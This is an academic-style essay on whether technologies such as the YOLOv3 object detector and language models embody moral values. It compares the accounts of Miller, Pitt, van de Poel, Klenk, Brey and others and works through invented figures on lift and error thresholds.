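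Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the story about Moses is true. Heyndels doesn't need to, since a possible counterexample is enough to refute the strong form of the neutrality thesis. An imaginary official who built low bridges purely out of racism would be as good a counterexample as Moses.

Miller's best-known example, the low bridges, may fail his own Values-Principle. If the engineers were right, the bridges had another reasonable justification, so the principle gives no grounds for calling them racist. This would hold even if Moses was delighted to keep Black families off the beach, because the principle concerns what could justify a feature, not what its designer felt.

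### Why durability matters

Pitt can also admit that artefacts carry values but say that this is trivial, because every human decision involves values. He draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Miller replies that technology differs from other decisions because it lasts. American attitudes to race have changed greatly since Moses's time, but his bridges still restrict who can use the parkways.

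This argument doesn't depend on the story about Moses. The designers of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. Software can be hard to replace too. As of 2016, computers from the 1970s that used 8-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal. In 2015, a single Commodore Amiga that a high school student had programmed in the 1980s was still running the air conditioning at 19 schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and replacing it would have cost at least $1.5 million.

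Miller is right that decisions like these are not trivial, since they bind people who had no part in them. But it is less clear that the decisions leave lasting values in the artefacts. The subway's stairs keep out wheelchair users today even if everyone who runs the system wants to let them in. Pitt could say that the stairs preserve the effects of an old decision, but not the values the designers held when they made it. Likewise, the weaknesses of a detector with published weights may remain after its developer loses interest in it, but this alone does not make them values.

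### From single-purpose devices to detectors

The strongest counterexample to Pitt is an artefact with a single purpose. The philosopher Eric Katz argued in 2005 that the Nazis designed evil into the death camps. Miller reports that Katz based this on physical details. The furnaces had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces so that they could burn bodies faster. They had no ornament and mixed the ashes of different people, because no families would be holding funerals. The Nazis designed the gas chambers to kill efficiently and in secret.

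These features served mass murder and had no other reasonable justification, so they clearly meet the Values-Principle. The too-many-values argument also fails here. The builders may have had many motives, including money and promotion, but nobody would call it arbitrary to single out extermination as the purpose of the gas chambers. Pitt could still say that the evil was entirely in the people, but he would then have to describe the furnaces without mentioning their purpose, which is the reason for nearly every detail.

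The principle supports a much weaker conclusion about a general object detector. YOLOv3's speed makes it possible to follow a suspect through a crowd, but a car needs the same speed to brake in time. The label "person" helps with both tracking pedestrians and avoiding them. Detecting objects at three scales helps find distant people, but also distant zebras. Every feature has some other reasonable justification, so the principle gives no reason to say that the detector embodies surveillance or road safety. Even a detector that deletes every box labelled "person" to protect privacy might not count as embodying privacy, since a wildlife survey could want the same step to keep rangers out of its count.

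This is the best form of the argument that general-purpose capabilities are value-neutral. It doesn't depend on Pitt's definition of a value or his claim that values are unidentifiable. A defender can accept that gas chambers are value-laden and claim only that a feature with many uses is poor evidence of commitment to any one of them. The argument is stronger for more general capabilities.

It still doesn't show that the detector is neutral. The Values-Principle is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, and Miller acknowledges that it misses some cases. His examples are a Hewlett-Packard camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and early colour film, which laboratories calibrated using a photograph of a white woman and which captured light skin much better than dark skin. No part of the camera or the film had racism as its function, but Miller thinks both may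 reveal their makers' tacit judgements about whose needs mattered. A general detector could have the same flaw if its developers never checked whom it fails to detect.

The clause about other justifications also gives designers a lot of leeway. Bars on a bench can help an elderly person stand up, so a city that installed them to drive away the homeless can give an innocent explanation. The word "reasonable" has to exclude such pretexts, but Miller gives no rule for doing that. The principle works better on downstream products, such as a gun sight with a built-in detector.

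### Functions beyond the designer's intentions

Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong by treating artefacts as mere physical objects. Physics can give the mass and shape of a hammer, but it cannot say that the hammer is a bad one, or that a car has broken down. Such judgements depend on what the thing is for, so an artefact's function is part of what it is. Heyndels distinguishes four kinds of function:

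| | Helps explain why the artefact exists or stays in use | Contributes to a larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A sea dike protects people from floods | The dike works with canals and pumping stations to control water |
| Not intended | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity | A camera that cannot track dark faces adds to social inequality |

People can discover functions of all these kinds empirically. Historians search for evidence of what designers intended, and anthropologists can work out what a totem pole does for a tribe whose members have never thought about it. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies a moral value if its original function was morally good or bad and most of its uses deserve the same judgement. The value can change if most later uses deserve the opposite judgement. Heyndels intends this account to answer Michael Klenk, who had criticised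 Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes for tying an artefact's values to its designer's intentions alone.

This is a better reply to Pitt than most of Miller's, but it does not show that a general detector is value-laden. The detector's intended function is to find objects, which is neither good nor bad, and its uses vary too much to settle whether it embodies a value. If surveillance later became its main use, Heyndels's reasoning suggests that the detector might come to embody a bad value, even though its weights had not changed. A defender of neutrality would say that the value comes from the use.

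Unintended functions are more promising for critics. In 2023 Pitt addressed face recognition programs that were worse at identifying Black people, and attributed the bias to the programmers who had trained them. Costa and Andrade answer that a program can be unfair even if its programmers were not biased. They seem right, and Heyndels can explain why this matters, since the program contributes to an unequal system whatever anyone intended. But almost everything contributes to almost every system. Heyndels admits that a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy, so critics need a way to separate a program's significant contributions from its incidental ones.

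### Double-charged technology

The philosopher Luciano Floridi rejects the word "neutral" altogether. In OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023), he compares two still balls, one with no forces acting on it and the other held in place by equal forces pushing in opposite directions. He argues that technology is never like the first ball, because people always design it for some uses rather than others and with some values in mind. At most it is like the second. He calls such technology "double-charged", meaning that it has a pull towards both good and evil, and the two may or may not balance.

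Designers can change the balance between good and harmful uses. An ordinary knife is fairly even, but a child's small, blunt butter knife could hardly kill anyone, while a bayonet is long and sharp enough to reach the heart. Floridi compares AI and other digital technologies to a Swiss Army knife. He thinks that when people design them properly, the pull towards good is much stronger, and harmful uses are exceptions to correct. He accepts that countries may reasonably disagree about particular cases, such as face recognition, which he says the EU's AI Act treats as likely to bring more risks than advantages.

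Floridi's account suits general-purpose capabilities in one respect, since it lets someone criticise a design without finding a single purpose behind it. But he offers no way to measure the charges, and his claim that AI favours good when properly designed is nearly true by definition. If the charges balance, his view resembles what Heyndels calls a weak version of neutrality, on which artefacts hold conflicting values that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up these values. For a detector, the result would also depend on who was using it and how often, which brings back the defender's point that the good and evil lie in the uses.

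### What depends on the answer

Miller thinks the debate matters in practice, first for questions of responsibility. At the Nuremberg trials, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as a technical man unconcerned with politics, which Katz sees as an appeal to the neutrality of architecture. Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, observed that the opposite theory, Ellul's view that technology develops by its own laws, similarly excuses inventors from blame. Neither excuse is good. Even if a detector is perfectly neutral, its developer still chose to make it and to give it to certain people.

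Belief in neutrality may also stop engineers from asking moral questions about their work. Speer later admitted that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, and said that the apparent neutrality of technology had left them without scruples. His account concerns the belief's effects, so it can't show that the belief is false. But it gives engineers good reason to be wary of assuming that someone else will handle the ethics.

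Finally, Miller argues that if some artefacts are evil in themselves, nobody should build them even in an emergency. He imagines a plague that turns most people into flesh-eating zombies, and survivors who consider building gas chambers to kill them. If gas chambers are neutral, the survivors may weigh the good uses against the bad, but if the chambers embody evil, Miller thinks the survivors must not build them at all. He anticipates the reply that engineers should refuse simply because they can expect evil uses, and answers that this is a weaker reason, since a neutral artefact must have good uses too. But an artefact could hold no values and still have no good uses, and an engineer who knew this would have a decisive reason not to build it.

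An absolute ban of this kind would rarely apply to a general detector, because the detector has so many legitimate uses. Its developer has to weigh the likely uses against one another whether or not the neutrality thesis is true.

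## Two tests for whether a design embodies a value

Miller's Values-Principle rarely settles whether a general-purpose tool embodies a value, because nearly every feature of such a tool has an innocent justification. Two other tests apply more widely. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, ask what the designers were trying to achieve. Michael Klenk, also at Delft, asks what the finished artefact enables people to do. The two tests give the same result for a sea dike but different results for a general object detector.

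### Designing for a value

Van de Poel and Kroes presented their test in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). An artefact embodies a value V if its designed properties can, under appropriate circumstances, achieve or contribute to V because its makers designed it for V. If designers aim at safety but their product is safe for some unrelated reason, it does not pass.

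The test covers only final values, meaning things that are good for their own sake, such as safety or health. A knife's usefulness for cutting doesn't count, since it gives nobody a reason to cut anything. Van de Poel and Kroes, like Heyndels, hold that an artefact is more than a physical object because it has a function, and they add that it has this function only in relation to what people intend.

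Four cases show how the test works:

- Engineers design a sea dike to protect people from floods, and a sound dike does protect them. It embodies safety.
- Someone can kill with a bread knife, but nobody designed it for killing, so it does not embody that disvalue.
- The designers of a badly made pacemaker wanted to improve people's well-being, but the device fails to do so. It does not embody well-being.
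- The designers of a recommender system want to show customers things they will like. In practice it keeps steering people into echo chambers, where they rarely meet an opposing view. The system contributes to untruth and disrespect, but it embodies neither, because nobody designed it for them.

An artefact can embody a value that isn't part of its function. A light bulb's function is to give light, but it can also embody sustainability if engineers successfully designed it to use little electricity. Van de Poel and Kroes treat Robert Moses's low bridges similarly. A bridge's function is to carry one road over another, but if Winner's story is true, these bridges also embody racism, as a side effect that Moses intended. They would still embody it even if an ordinary engineer would have had good reasons to build them just as low.

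The closest parallel to an object detector is the hygrometer, which measures humidity. A museum can use one to protect valuable paintings, but hygrometers in general are not made for that purpose, and using one for something else isn't misuse. So van de Poel and Kroes conclude that hygrometers embody no final value. They add that a special "museum hygrometer", if one were made, might have the function of protecting paintings.

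### Intended, embodied and realised values

The test depends on the distinction between intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those designers aim at. Embodied values are intended values that proper use would bring about. Realised values result from actual use. "Proper use" means following the use plan, the designers' account of what the artefact is for and how to use it.

The bad pacemaker does not embody its intended value. A speed bump embodies traffic safety, but it does not realise that value on a racing track, where drivers take it as fast as they can to show their skill. Conversely, one fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car embodies danger, because the circumstances may have been exceptional. Even a product that is used properly can fail to realise the value it embodies. Van de Poel (2024) points out in *Design for values* that products designed to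 save energy are often cheaper to run, so people may use them more and cancel out the saving.

These distinctions help identify what to fix. If the design embodies the intended value but people use it badly, changing how they use it may be enough. If the design never embodied the value, the design has to change. If the problem is a harm nobody foresaw, the designers may have to add a new value to their aims, such as fair treatment in a system that turns out to discriminate.

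Van de Poel applies this last possibility to the recommender system. He admits that it may seem wrong to say that the system embodies no disvalue, but he keeps the requirement of intention. He argues that once a harm recurs systematically, designers can no longer excuse it as unintended. They acquire a duty to redesign the system for the opposite value, and users may share that duty. Until they redesign it, the system fails to embody respect and truth, which is different from embodying disrespect and untruth.

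This difference will seem slight to someone whom the system has misled for years. Oddly, if a company knows about the harm and accepts it, its system still embodies no disvalue, however long this goes on, because the company isn't designing for untruth. The duty is more useful than the label, but van de Poel does not say how often a harm must recur before the duty arises. With a general model, it is also unclear who has to act. If shops keep using a detector to follow their customers, the fault may lie in the shops' systems, and the detector's developer cannot redesign copies that people have already downloaded.

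### Can intentions fix a value?

Klenk raises two objections to the intention test, and Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, accepts both. One is that intentions are hard to know, because they aren't visible in the finished object and the same feature can fit many of them. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Klenk acknowledges that design documents help, but a second manufacturer could copy the product exactly for a different purpose, and the two indistinguishable objects would then, by the intention test, embody different values.

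The general worry about knowing people's intentions is not very strong. Courts and historians establish what people intended all the time, and Redmon and Farhadi published their hopes for YOLOv3 along with the code. The point about copies is more serious for software, because every download of a model's weights is an exact copy, and the person downloading it may have plans that the developer never considered.

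The other objection is that if a value depends on what the designers intended, it is fixed when they make the artefact. The artefact could lose that value by ceasing to work, but it could not gain a new one. Yet people often find new purposes for old technology. Some have used portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons, and Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry as saying that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

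Van de Poel replies that an artefact is a physical structure together with a use plan, so people can redesign it without changing the structure. They do this when they work out a new use plan and pass it on to others, and the artefact may then embody a new value. Privately using a cassette player in an odd way doesn't count as redesign.

That works well for GPS but less well for a detector that thousands of people have downloaded, many of whom publish instructions for their own purposes. Each set of instructions would make a different artefact out of the same weights, one embodying conservation and another surveillance. This is consistent, but it comes close to the view of the test's opponents that values come from the people who use an artefact.

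### What an artefact lets people do

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, which are actions that an artefact makes possible or more likely for certain users in certain circumstances. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word, and one of his examples was a seat. A flat, rigid surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult, but not to a small child.

On Klenk's test, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives certain people, under certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome. If there is reason to oppose the ability, the artefact embodies a disvalue. An AK-47 lets people kill easily, so it is morally bad, whatever its designer intended. The test avoids both of Klenk's objections to the earlier one, because people can find out by investigation what an artefact enables, and its value can change when users acquire new skills or circumstances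 change.

A defender of neutrality might say that this makes values depend on users after all. Klenk answers with the example of a rifle 3D-printed on an uninhabited planet. It has the capacity to shoot even though nobody will ever fire it. Similarly, someone can be disposed to panic in confined spaces without ever having been in one. The example shows that an affordance can exist without being used. But a defender of neutrality can accept this and still say that only killing is bad, so Klenk needs the further claim that enabling people to kill is bad in itself. He supports it by comparing affordances with dispositions such as truthfulness, which seem valuable even when nothing triggers them. But truthfulness is a trait of persons, so the comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks that only persons and their acts can be good or bad.

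Van de Poel's main complaint about dropping intention is that artefacts would embody too many values. There are always ways to misuse a thing, and the bread knife would embody killing again. Klenk discusses an extreme case, a comic film about a murderer who takes years to kill a man with a spoon. To keep spoons from counting as weapons, he suggests grading affordances by three questions:

- How many people would have the ability?
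- How likely would they be to succeed if they tried?
- How normal are the circumstances in which this happens?

These questions settle the case of the spoon but not that of the bread knife, which is in almost every kitchen and can kill in normal circumstances. Klenk could accept that the knife has some disvalue but that its usefulness is much greater. Van de Poel would probably see that as proof of his point.

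### Narrowing the list

Tollon tries to improve the affordance test in two ways. One is to distinguish affordances that are meaningful to a person from those that are merely relevant. A path through a forest may be just a way out for one walker but the way home for another. The other is to grade affordances by their force, from inviting to demanding. An AK-47 and a small handgun both let people kill, but Tollon considers the AK-47 more demanding. Defaults also have force. When British employers had to enrol workers in pensions automatically, with a right to opt out, participation among eligible private sector workers rose by 37 percentage points.

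Force is a useful addition. A camera system that comes with person-tracking switched on encourages tracking much more than a bare detector, whose user has to write or install the tracking software. Meaningfulness is less helpful for showing that a value is in the artefact, because it depends on the user's history and concerns. The gun example is also a problem, because Tollon explains the AK-47's greater force partly by saying that its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, and the affordance test was meant to avoid relying on designers' intentions.

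An older proposal, from Brey's (2009) *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, gets closer to ordinary judgements about these cases. Brey argues that an artefact can have a built-in tendency towards certain consequences if they follow from all its central uses, meaning the common and accepted uses that keep people making it. A petrol car burns fuel and pollutes the air whether its owner commutes in it or drives a taxi. It does neither as a museum piece or a barricade, but nobody would keep producing cars for those purposes. If such a tendency promotes or harms a value, the artefact has an embedded value or disvalue. For example, software that contains spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses.

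On this account, the bread knife does not embody a harmful value, because its central use is cutting bread. The recommender system does embody one if its ordinary use really produces echo chambers. Brey does not require anyone to have intended the harm. For example, a cash machine with long written instructions excludes many people in a neighbourhood where few can read, even if its designers just had other customers in mind.

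Brey argues that built-in consequences are more likely the more an artefact acts on its own and the more fixed its context is. A hammer ranks low on both counts. An overpass 180 centimetres high stops tall vehicles anywhere, but it keeps out a racial group only where that group depends on buses. A detector is somewhere in between, because it processes video without help but the deployer almost entirely determines what happens next. Brey's account therefore suggests that a detector by itself has few embedded values, while the same detector in a station's camera network may have several.

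### Values in a system that adapts

Van de Poel later extended the intention test from single artefacts to whole AI systems, which he divides into five building blocks. A station's security system could contain all of them:

| Building block | Example in a station |
|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | The cameras, and a detector with fixed weights |
| Human agents | The guards |
| Institutions, meaning rules for people | A rule that guards may not look up their acquaintances |
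| Artificial agents, meaning programs that act on their own and adapt | A program that learns where to point the cameras |
| Technical norms, meaning rules in code for those programs | An instruction to delete footage after a day |

A system embodies a value if it contributes to that value because of components that people designed for that purpose, even if its other components don't embody the value. The station's system could therefore embody privacy because of the deletion instruction and the rule for guards, even though the detector embodies no value. Similarly, a deployer can build a value into a product that uses a general-purpose model without getting that value from the model's developer.

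But a system that can adapt can also lose values it embodies. Van de Poel says that an artificial agent "disembodies" a value if it changes so that, under normal circumstances, it no longer contributes to a value it once embodied. Suppose the designers of the camera program made it zoom in on faces only during an alarm, to protect privacy. If it also learns from the guards' approval, and the guards like close-ups, it might begin zooming in on everyone without anybody having decided to abandon privacy.

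Van de Poel recommends limiting how far such agents can adapt and continuing to monitor and redesign them. He also suggests making some of the technical norms unchangeable, and thinks these norms may sometimes be a better place for values than the agents. A detector with fixed weights cannot disembody a value by itself. A deployer who trains it further is redesigning it, so the deployer's intentions become relevant.

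Van de Poel holds that agents that pick up their values from their surroundings embody none at first, because nobody designed those values in. By this reasoning, a language model that became polite only by learning from internet text does not embody politeness, but a model that its developer made polite in post-training does, even if the two give identical replies.

### The detector under both tests

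Under the intention test, YOLOv3 is like the hygrometer. Redmon and Farhadi designed it to find objects quickly and accurately, which is neither good nor bad in itself. They hoped people would use it to count zebras, but they didn't design it for that purpose, so the detector embodies no moral value. If a carmaker trains the same network to recognise pedestrians and connects it to the brakes, the resulting system is more like a museum hygrometer, and it embodies safety if it works.

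The affordance test gives a different answer. With some extra software, YOLOv3 lets anyone with a camera and a little programming skill track people through live video. It also lets carmakers build braking systems. There is reason to welcome the braking and to oppose much of the tracking, so the detector embodies both a value and a disvalue. The size of the disvalue depends on the users, because only someone with cameras all over a city can track a person across it.

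The results change again for a version that deletes every box labelled "person" to protect privacy:

| | Intention test | Affordance test |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 as published | No moral value | Both good and bad values |
| YOLOv3 with every "person" box deleted | Privacy | Nearly the same as YOLOv3 for programmers, who can undo the change; some privacy where users cannot |
| A pedestrian-braking system that works | Safety | Safety |

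The intention test sharply distinguishes the first two detectors, although they would have much the same effect if programmers were the main users. The affordance test is more informative for deciding whether to release a detector, while the intention test is better for judging the developer's character. People can use both tests. Klenk accepts that intentions might also give an artefact values, and Van de Poel cites both use plans and affordances as reasons why values that designers build in are more likely to be realised.

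Neither test deals well with a detector that often misses dark-skinned pedestrians because its developers never checked. The intention test implies only that the detector fails to embody fairness. Klenk's test concerns the abilities that an artefact gives people, but the problem here is an ability that the detector doesn't give. Brey's account does better, because the detector would treat people unequally in most uses that involve people.

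Unlike detectors, language models have an affordance that recurs across very different uses. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that such systems invite users to experience their output as if a person had produced it. He calls this "experience-as-real" and gives the example of a woman who confides in a chatbot as she would in an old friend. Users don't have to believe that the chatbot is conscious. The same tendency appears when people treat a model as an adviser or a collaborator, and Klenk thinks that conversational interfaces strengthen it. He leaves open whether the affordance is valuable. Still, it is a better candidate for a built-in tendency than anything in a bare detector, because people don't experience a detector's boxes and scores as coming from a person.

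### Equal help, unequal results

To say that an artefact makes an action "likelier" can mean two things. Klenk mostly means that people who try to do something are more likely to succeed. A paved road enables people to cycle, as he notes, without necessarily making more of them do it. But the number of times a use actually occurs also depends on how many people want it and can pay for it. A simple measure helps to separate these factors. Let the lift of a use be

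lift = likelihood of the use with the artefact available ÷ likelihood without it

A lift of 1 means the artefact makes no difference. As an invented example, suppose 500 conservation groups in a country want to count wildlife from video, and 1,000 shops, stations and police forces want to track crowds. The crowd trackers have more money, so more of them would go ahead even without a good detector, by paying people to watch the screens.

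| Invented figures | Wildlife counting | Crowd tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that want it | 500 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood that each does it without the detector | 5% | 20% |
| Likelihood that each does it with the detector | 20% | 80% |
| Lift | 4 | 4 |
| Projects without the detector | 25 | 200 |
| Projects with the detector | 100 | 800 |
| Extra projects | 75 | 600 |

The detector gives equal lift to both uses, yet eight in every nine projects track crowds. There are twice as many organisations that want crowd tracking, and each was four times as likely to do it in the first place. The ratio of tracking to counting is therefore 8 to 1 before the detector arrives, and it stays there, because

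ratio with the detector = ratio without it × (lift for tracking ÷ lift for counting)

When the lifts are equal, the last term is 1.

This also limits what a developer can achieve through design. Suppose the developer halves the lift for tracking, to 2, without making the detector worse at counting animals. There would be 400 tracking projects and 100 counting projects, so four in every five would still track crowds. To get equal numbers, the developer would have to reduce the lift for tracking to 0.5, which means the detector would have to make crowd tracking rarer than it would be if the detector did not exist.

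A critic could reasonably measure differences instead of lift and conclude that the detector favours tracking, since it raises the likelihood of tracking by 60 percentage points and the likelihood of counting by 15. The result also depends on what "without it" means. If an equally good rival detector is available at the same price, the lift of any one detector is close to 1 for both uses, even though the lift of object detection as a whole is still 4.

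Supporters and critics could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the detector is neutral, because they could mean different things by the word. The detector is neutral in the sense that nobody designed it for either use, and in the sense that it multiplies both by the same amount, but not in the sense that its good and bad effects balance. Multiplying both uses equally gives no reason to expect such a balance, though people who call a technology neutral because it has both good and bad uses often seem to assume that the effects will roughly balance. In OEB Insights, Floridi uses the term "value-static" for technology held still by opposing forces. The term fits the detector's design, which helps both sides equally, but not the country in the example, which gains eight tracking projects for every counting project.

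On Brey's account, the detector could even have an embedded disvalue, given the same figures. If the crowd trackers pay for its upkeep, tracking is its central use and wildlife counting is peripheral, so the detector has a built-in tendency to harm privacy. Because Brey's built-in consequences are always relative to typical uses, a change in the main customers could remove the disvalue without any change to the weights, as on Heyndels's account.

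## Where values enter a general model

The detector in the invented example raised the likelihood of wildlife counting and crowd tracking by the same factor. Real models rarely help all their possible uses equally, because developers decide what a model should be good at, what it learns from, which mistakes count most and how it should behave. Developers make some of these decisions in order to build in a moral value. Other decisions make the model work better for some people and purposes than for others, often unintentionally.

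### Which tasks count as progress

Researchers usually judge a new method by its score on a benchmark, so the available benchmarks influence what they try to improve. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) discusses one example, the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. People commonly attribute this rise to deep learning's success in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs.

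In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what the field was rewarding. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. Pairs of readers checked 40% of the papers independently and agreed on 87% of the labels, though agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

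| What the paper does | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation, meaning good results on new data or tasks | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Gives some justification of how the project meets a need in society | 15% |
| Mentions any possible negative effect | 2% |
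| Mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

A value here is any property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. Most of the values at the top of the table are therefore performance values, and a defender of the neutrality thesis can accept all of the table's counts. Birhane and colleagues argue, however, that these values favour people who are already powerful. Their best evidence concerns efficiency. Of the papers that presented efficiency as desirable, only 15% described needing few resources as desirable. Many presented efficiency as a way to train larger models or use more data, and none gave evidence that it helps people who have little computing power. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

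The counts show what authors expected reviewers to reward, but they don't measure what the resulting models do. Some papers, such as one on a faster way to project a vector, may also have no particular social effect to discuss. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) takes the counts to suggest that AI researchers are predisposed to produce evidence of AI's benefits rather than its harms. That is plausible for the papers in the sample, since some of them dealt with identifying people in images or swapping faces and still mentioned no harm.

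The figure for negative effects is now out of date, because NeurIPS has since added a checklist on which authors report whether they discuss both the positive and the negative effects of their work on society. The emphasis on performance has lasted longer. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, and found that abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches favour values that are easy to spot, so this result is better evidence about common values than about rare ones.

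*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers used a language model to match the benchmarks' tasks to a US government list of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimated that management work is 88% digital, yet it accounted for only 1.4% of the examples. Legal work accounted for 0.3%.

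Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to convenience. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't easily check whether a manager made a wise decision. If they are right, nobody designed agents to favour programmers over lawyers, so the agents embody no such preference under van de Poel and Kroes's intention test. The effect on use could still be large, because companies train agents on similar tasks, which would make the agents more useful for programming than for management. Wang and colleagues concede that better programming can also speed up work in other fields, which would make the imbalance less serious.

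Other researchers choose their tasks with an explicit value in mind. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that earlier benchmarks select work by its economic value and so encourage developers to replace workers. They started from a survey in which over 1,500 workers rated their duties by how much they would like to hand them over to AI. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against sources. In GDPval, an earlier benchmark, the model receives a ready-made packet of sources and has to edit an article. Training a model to check facts would produce a different assistant from training it to edit.

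In May 2026 the best agent that Li and colleagues tested scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench, while leading models were scoring above 70 on GDPval. JobBench also uses messier files and stricter marking, so the gap doesn't prove that developers had neglected what workers want. Li and colleagues did consider economics, since they ranked the occupations by total wages. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) sides with workers more openly, and presents its concern for them as a position rather than a fact. It analyses how a badly weighted benchmark score can draw companies' efforts away from the abilities that matter most for people's welfare.

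Even making a model general favours some values over others. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) considered why a medical-imaging researcher might adapt a general model or train a new one from scratch. Adapting a general model takes less data and effort, which especially helps researchers in poorer countries. A purpose-built model is usually smaller and faster, and doctors may trust it more because they can better understand how it works. The benefit to poorer countries complicates the claim that generality serves the powerful, though Baxter and Germani also worry that these countries could come to depend on whoever hosts the models.

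### Data and labels

The labels in an object detector's training data determine what it can find. The COCO image dataset has 80 labels, including "zebra" and "giraffe" but not "deer" or "wheelchair". A detector trained on COCO can count zebras immediately, but someone who wants to count wheelchair users passing through a station must first collect photographs and train it further.

Birhane and colleagues criticise the common assumption that every example has one correct label, regardless of who defined the categories. This criticism has little force for a label such as "zebra" but much more for "suspicious behaviour", because whoever writes the labelling instructions has to decide what people may do in public without attracting attention. A detector trained on such labels would apply that decision even in places with different customs. A general detector with only everyday labels mostly avoids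 this problem, so a defender of neutrality could reasonably treat it differently.

Language models learn from unlabelled text, but people still choose which text to use. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was in English. The data contained 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones, a ratio of more than 900 to 1. English probably dominated because English text was plentiful and easy to collect, so the imbalance isn't evidence that OpenAI valued English speakers more, but the model was still more useful to them.

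### How bad is a mistake?

Values in the choice of a topic or a dataset needn't trouble someone who believes that the technical work is neutral. Scientists have long replied that such choices come before science and are not part of it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought this reply had some force, and offered an argument that it doesn't touch:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
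2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, it would be to make a mistake.
4. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner points out that we would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists who follow statistical conventions still have to judge how much evidence is enough. Testing at the 5% level, for instance, means accepting a one-in-20 risk of a false positive, and statistics alone can't establish that this is the right risk to take.

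The same judgement comes up whenever a program sorts people. Suppose a program compares the faces of 10,000 passers-by with a list of wanted people, 10 of the passers-by are on the list, and the police stop everyone the program flags. At a sensitive setting, the program flags 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so the police stop 9 wanted people and about 100 others. At a cautious setting, it flags 60% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so the police stop 6 wanted people and about 10 others.

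| Invented figures | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting | Program switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Wanted people missed | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrongful stops | about 100 | about 10 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | about 101 | about 14 | 10 |

Moving from the cautious setting to the sensitive one means 3 more finds and about 90 more wrongful stops, or 30 stops for each extra find. The sensitive setting is therefore better only if

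benefit of finding one wanted person > 30 × harm of one wrongful stop

Most people would probably accept that trade if the 10 were planning a bombing, and reject it if they had unpaid parking fines. The program's accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether the trade is acceptable. Counting all mistakes equally is also a value judgment, because it treats missing a bomber as no worse than briefly stopping an innocent person, and it would make switching the program off the best policy.

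### What the deployer can and cannot set

The neutralist can reply, with good reason, that the deployer sets the threshold. The developer supplies a score for each face, and the police decide how high it must be before they stop anyone. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made essentially this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. For example, the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, so nobody can tell from the hypothesis alone how bad a mistake would be. A scientific law bears on so many decisions that there is no single measure of how bad an error would be.

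Rudner had anticipated part of this. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, which again requires a value judgement. The dispute continues. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's recent defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey's objection. Jeffrey's argument seems especially apt for general-purpose models, because the developer of a detector produces scores without knowing whether they will be used on zebras or suspects.

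But the threshold only partly determines who suffers from mistakes. The deployer can choose only among the settings the program offers. If the program can find 90% of wanted people only by wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, no threshold will find 90% while wrongly flagging just 0.1%. Better training might make that possible, and the developer decides whether to spend money on it or on something else.

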